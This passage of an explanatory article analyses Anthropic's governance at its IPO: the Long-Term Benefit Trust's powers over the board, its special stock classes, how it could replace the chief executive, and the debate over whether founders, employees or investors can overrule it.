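If no majority of the members agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if one founder left and the other six divided three to three over a board candidate, public investors would decide the election. Otherwise they cannot outvote the founders, because the Class A shares together never carry more than 49.9% of the vote.

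The founders cannot use Class F to remove the trust's directors, so Class F does not directly protect them against a board that wants a new chief executive. But the trust has no power over the three directors whom stockholders elect. If the board dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive, he would remain a director for as long as the Founder LLC kept him on the board. He would receive notice of every special meeting and could argue for his reinstatement at each one.

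Once the Class F share is gone, directors will switch to three-year terms, and roughly a third of the seats will come up for election each year. This will slow down anyone who buys a large block of stock hoping to replace the board.

Staggered terms could also slow down the trust, because by default stockholders then need cause to remove a director. Unless the certificate preserves the trust's power to remove directors without cause, the trust would have to wait for elections to replace them. This will matter most after the founders are gone, when the trust will run the company, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1.

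### Who can overrule the trust

Before the IPO, the certificate gave other stockholders no way to overrule the trust, according to loops. It allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of stock. Loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

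Investors also lacked information about the trust. On October 22, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), called the trust opaque and reported that its terms were undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed its S-1 with 33 exhibits. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), they include the certificate and bylaws, the trust agreement and an agreement among the founders.

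The S-1 also introduced Class E stock, which goes to employees other than the founders. It has no economic value and carries a vote "only on certain limited matters". Employees lose the stock if they join a competitor.

The employees' vote matters because, on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support but not with their own 50.1% alone. Stokel-Walker likewise reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties.

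This would give an alliance of founders and employees a formal role, which it lacked at OpenAI in November 2023. If Anthropic's trust forced out a popular chief executive, the founders and employees could try to overrule the trust. Employees would also have a reason to stay during the dispute, since anyone who left for a rival would lose their vote.

Employees could also protect the trust. If the founders wanted to weaken it after a dispute over safety, staff who shared the trustees' concerns could refuse to help. So the trust's position depends partly on whether the trustees can explain a decision to the people who build the models. OpenAI's board failed to do this in 2023.

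Anthropic has also considered what would happen if the trust lost its Class T stock to someone with no commitment to the mission. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, KSL reports. Those provisions would limit what the new holder could demand, but the holder would still choose most of the people who interpret them.

Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, but Anthropic blacked out the targets and many other commercial details. A board that delayed a profitable model might put some of that money at risk, and outsiders cannot tell how much. Commercial partners can therefore use contracts to put pressure on the board even if they have no votes.

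It is also unclear how freely the trust can choose directors. loops noticed that the old certificate referred to a Voting Agreement involving the trust, which might have committed the trust to appointing directors in a particular way. Rijo's list of exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement but no document called a Voting Agreement. The IPO may have ended or replaced the Voting Agreement.

### Advance notice of what the company plans

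Under the certificate described in October, Anthropic had to notify the trust before taking certain actions. The examples loops gives are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The likely purpose is to let the trust stop such a step through its directors.

A right to notice does not by itself let the trust block important decisions, although the Bilanz article describes the trust as able to do so. In October 2026, the trust's three directors could have voted against a transfer and still lost on the chief executive's tie-break. To block it, the trust would have had to elect a fourth director before the vote, so the value of the notice depended on whether it arrived early enough.

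Notice also has to reach people who can judge it. A trustee who hears that Anthropic plans to transfer a model must decide whether the model is dangerous, whether the recipient is trustworthy and whether the directors are already handling the matter. Trustees who lack technical staff would need advice quickly, perhaps from the executives whose plan they were reviewing.

### How quickly the trust could change the leadership

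Suppose the trustees decide on a Monday that Anthropic needs a new chief executive, but one of the four board seats they fill is vacant. The three directors they have elected agree. The table is based on the assumptions that the trustees decide by simple majority, that the trust can act by written consent, and that the bylaws require 48 hours' notice of a special board meeting.

| Step | Support needed | Earliest time | What could delay it |
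|---|---|---|---|
| The trustees agree to act | 3 of the 4 trustees | Monday morning | A two–two split, or too little information |
| The trust elects a fourth director | The trust alone, as the only holder of Class T | Monday afternoon | No candidate ready to serve |
| Someone calls a special board meeting and notifies all seven directors | Whoever the bylaws allow to call one | Monday evening | A bylaw that gives this power only to the chair |
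| The board votes on the chief executive | 4 of the 7 directors, if all attend | Wednesday evening | One of the four is absent or has doubts |

The trust could therefore change the leadership in about two days if it had prepared everything beforehand. If the trust already had four directors who favoured dismissal, it would not need to act, because those four could call the meeting themselves or raise the matter without warning at a regular one.

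If the trust's own directors opposed the dismissal, the trust would have to replace them first. With four seats filled and two directors opposed, it would need two new directors. Under the rules, this would add no time, because the trust can remove and elect several directors in one document.

Acting through newly elected directors could add weeks. Directors owe their duties to Anthropic and its stockholders, not to the trust that elected them, so the new ones would have to make up their own minds. A careful director might reasonably refuse to dismiss the chief executive within days of joining the board. Finding such directors may take even longer. The vacancy Kreps left lasted more than four months, and *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier post on LessWrong, criticized the trust for not filling another empty seat.

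Anthropic's trust cannot remove the three directors whom stockholders elect, so it cannot use the two-step written consent that OpenAI's 2016 bylaws allowed. Both Amodeis would have to sign a board consent, so the trust's directors would need to hold a meeting instead. If they called a special meeting, Dario Amodei would probably learn of it before the vote.

Two days would give the founders time to contact employees and prepare to overrule the trust. They might not finish before the vote, but they could continue afterwards. A new chief executive could then take charge on Wednesday without knowing whether the trust would still have its powers a month later. Before electing the first new director, the trust would need public reasons for the dismissal and a successor whom employees could accept.

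### Is the trust powerless?

Stockholders normally choose the directors of a public benefit corporation, even though those directors must weigh the public interest. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a remedy for this weakness, one that gives directors the accountability and incentives to balance profit against the public benefit at "key junctures". Directors can delay a dangerous model at a financial loss without fearing that investors will vote most of them out.

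On this view, the trust only has to choose people who will make good decisions when the stakes are high; it doesn't need to run the company. Most of its influence would come well before any crisis. In late October 2026, both members of the board's safety and risk committee held seats that the trust fills.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the best-known criticism, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum before the S-1. It pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms Anthropic had not published. The company had therefore not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The post drew partly on a description of the trust by the law professor John Morley and his co-authors.

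A related worry was that investors could control the trustees by taking the trust to court. The trust agreement allowed enforcement by the company and by groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough, which seemed to give investors this power. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later reported a claim that such a clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules, but had not verified this and remained somewhat suspicious. Without such a clause, there might be nobody to stop trustees who abused their position, so the clause is not in itself evidence that the trust is weak.

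Defenders of the trust replied online that its powers mattered even though they were limited. Others might be able to overrule the trustees, but they would first have to assemble a large majority and explain in public why they wanted to disable a safety body. Critics answered that the possibility of being overruled could make trustees timid. Investors would never need to use their power if the trustees avoided every decision that might provoke them. The trustees' most effective option might then be to resign in public protest.

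*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, June 2026) reported similar criticism from Harvard Law. The S-1 answers part of that criticism, because public investors cannot outvote the founders in general votes and have no say over the trust's directors. The criticism is more persuasive if "stockholders" means the founders and employees, who, on Mowshowitz's reading, can overrule the trust.

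Whether that is a serious flaw depends on whether the greater danger seems to come from investors or from the founders. If it comes from investors, the founders' votes reinforce the trust, because seven people committed to the mission help protect it from that pressure. Anthropic describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If the danger comes from the founders, the arrangement is much weaker. They would need employees' help to overrule the trust, but the employees work for them and may own valuable shares.

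Anthropic has defended the arrangements for changing the structure as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". This concern is reasonable because the trustees choose their own successors. They could become careless, fall out or pursue aims that nobody else shares, and without an override no one could easily correct them. But the override could also be used against trustees who are doing their job well, so the size of the employee majority it requires matters a lot.

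Mowshowitz raises another doubt, that the trust looks suited to good governance in general rather than AI safety. The backgrounds of the four trustees named in October support this. They have experience in global health, national security, economics and physics, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. They may be good at spotting a dishonest executive or a badly run board, but they might find it harder to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release when the company's own experts disagree.

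The trustees can fill the fifth seat themselves and could choose someone with that expertise. A fifth trustee would also end the risk of a two–two split.
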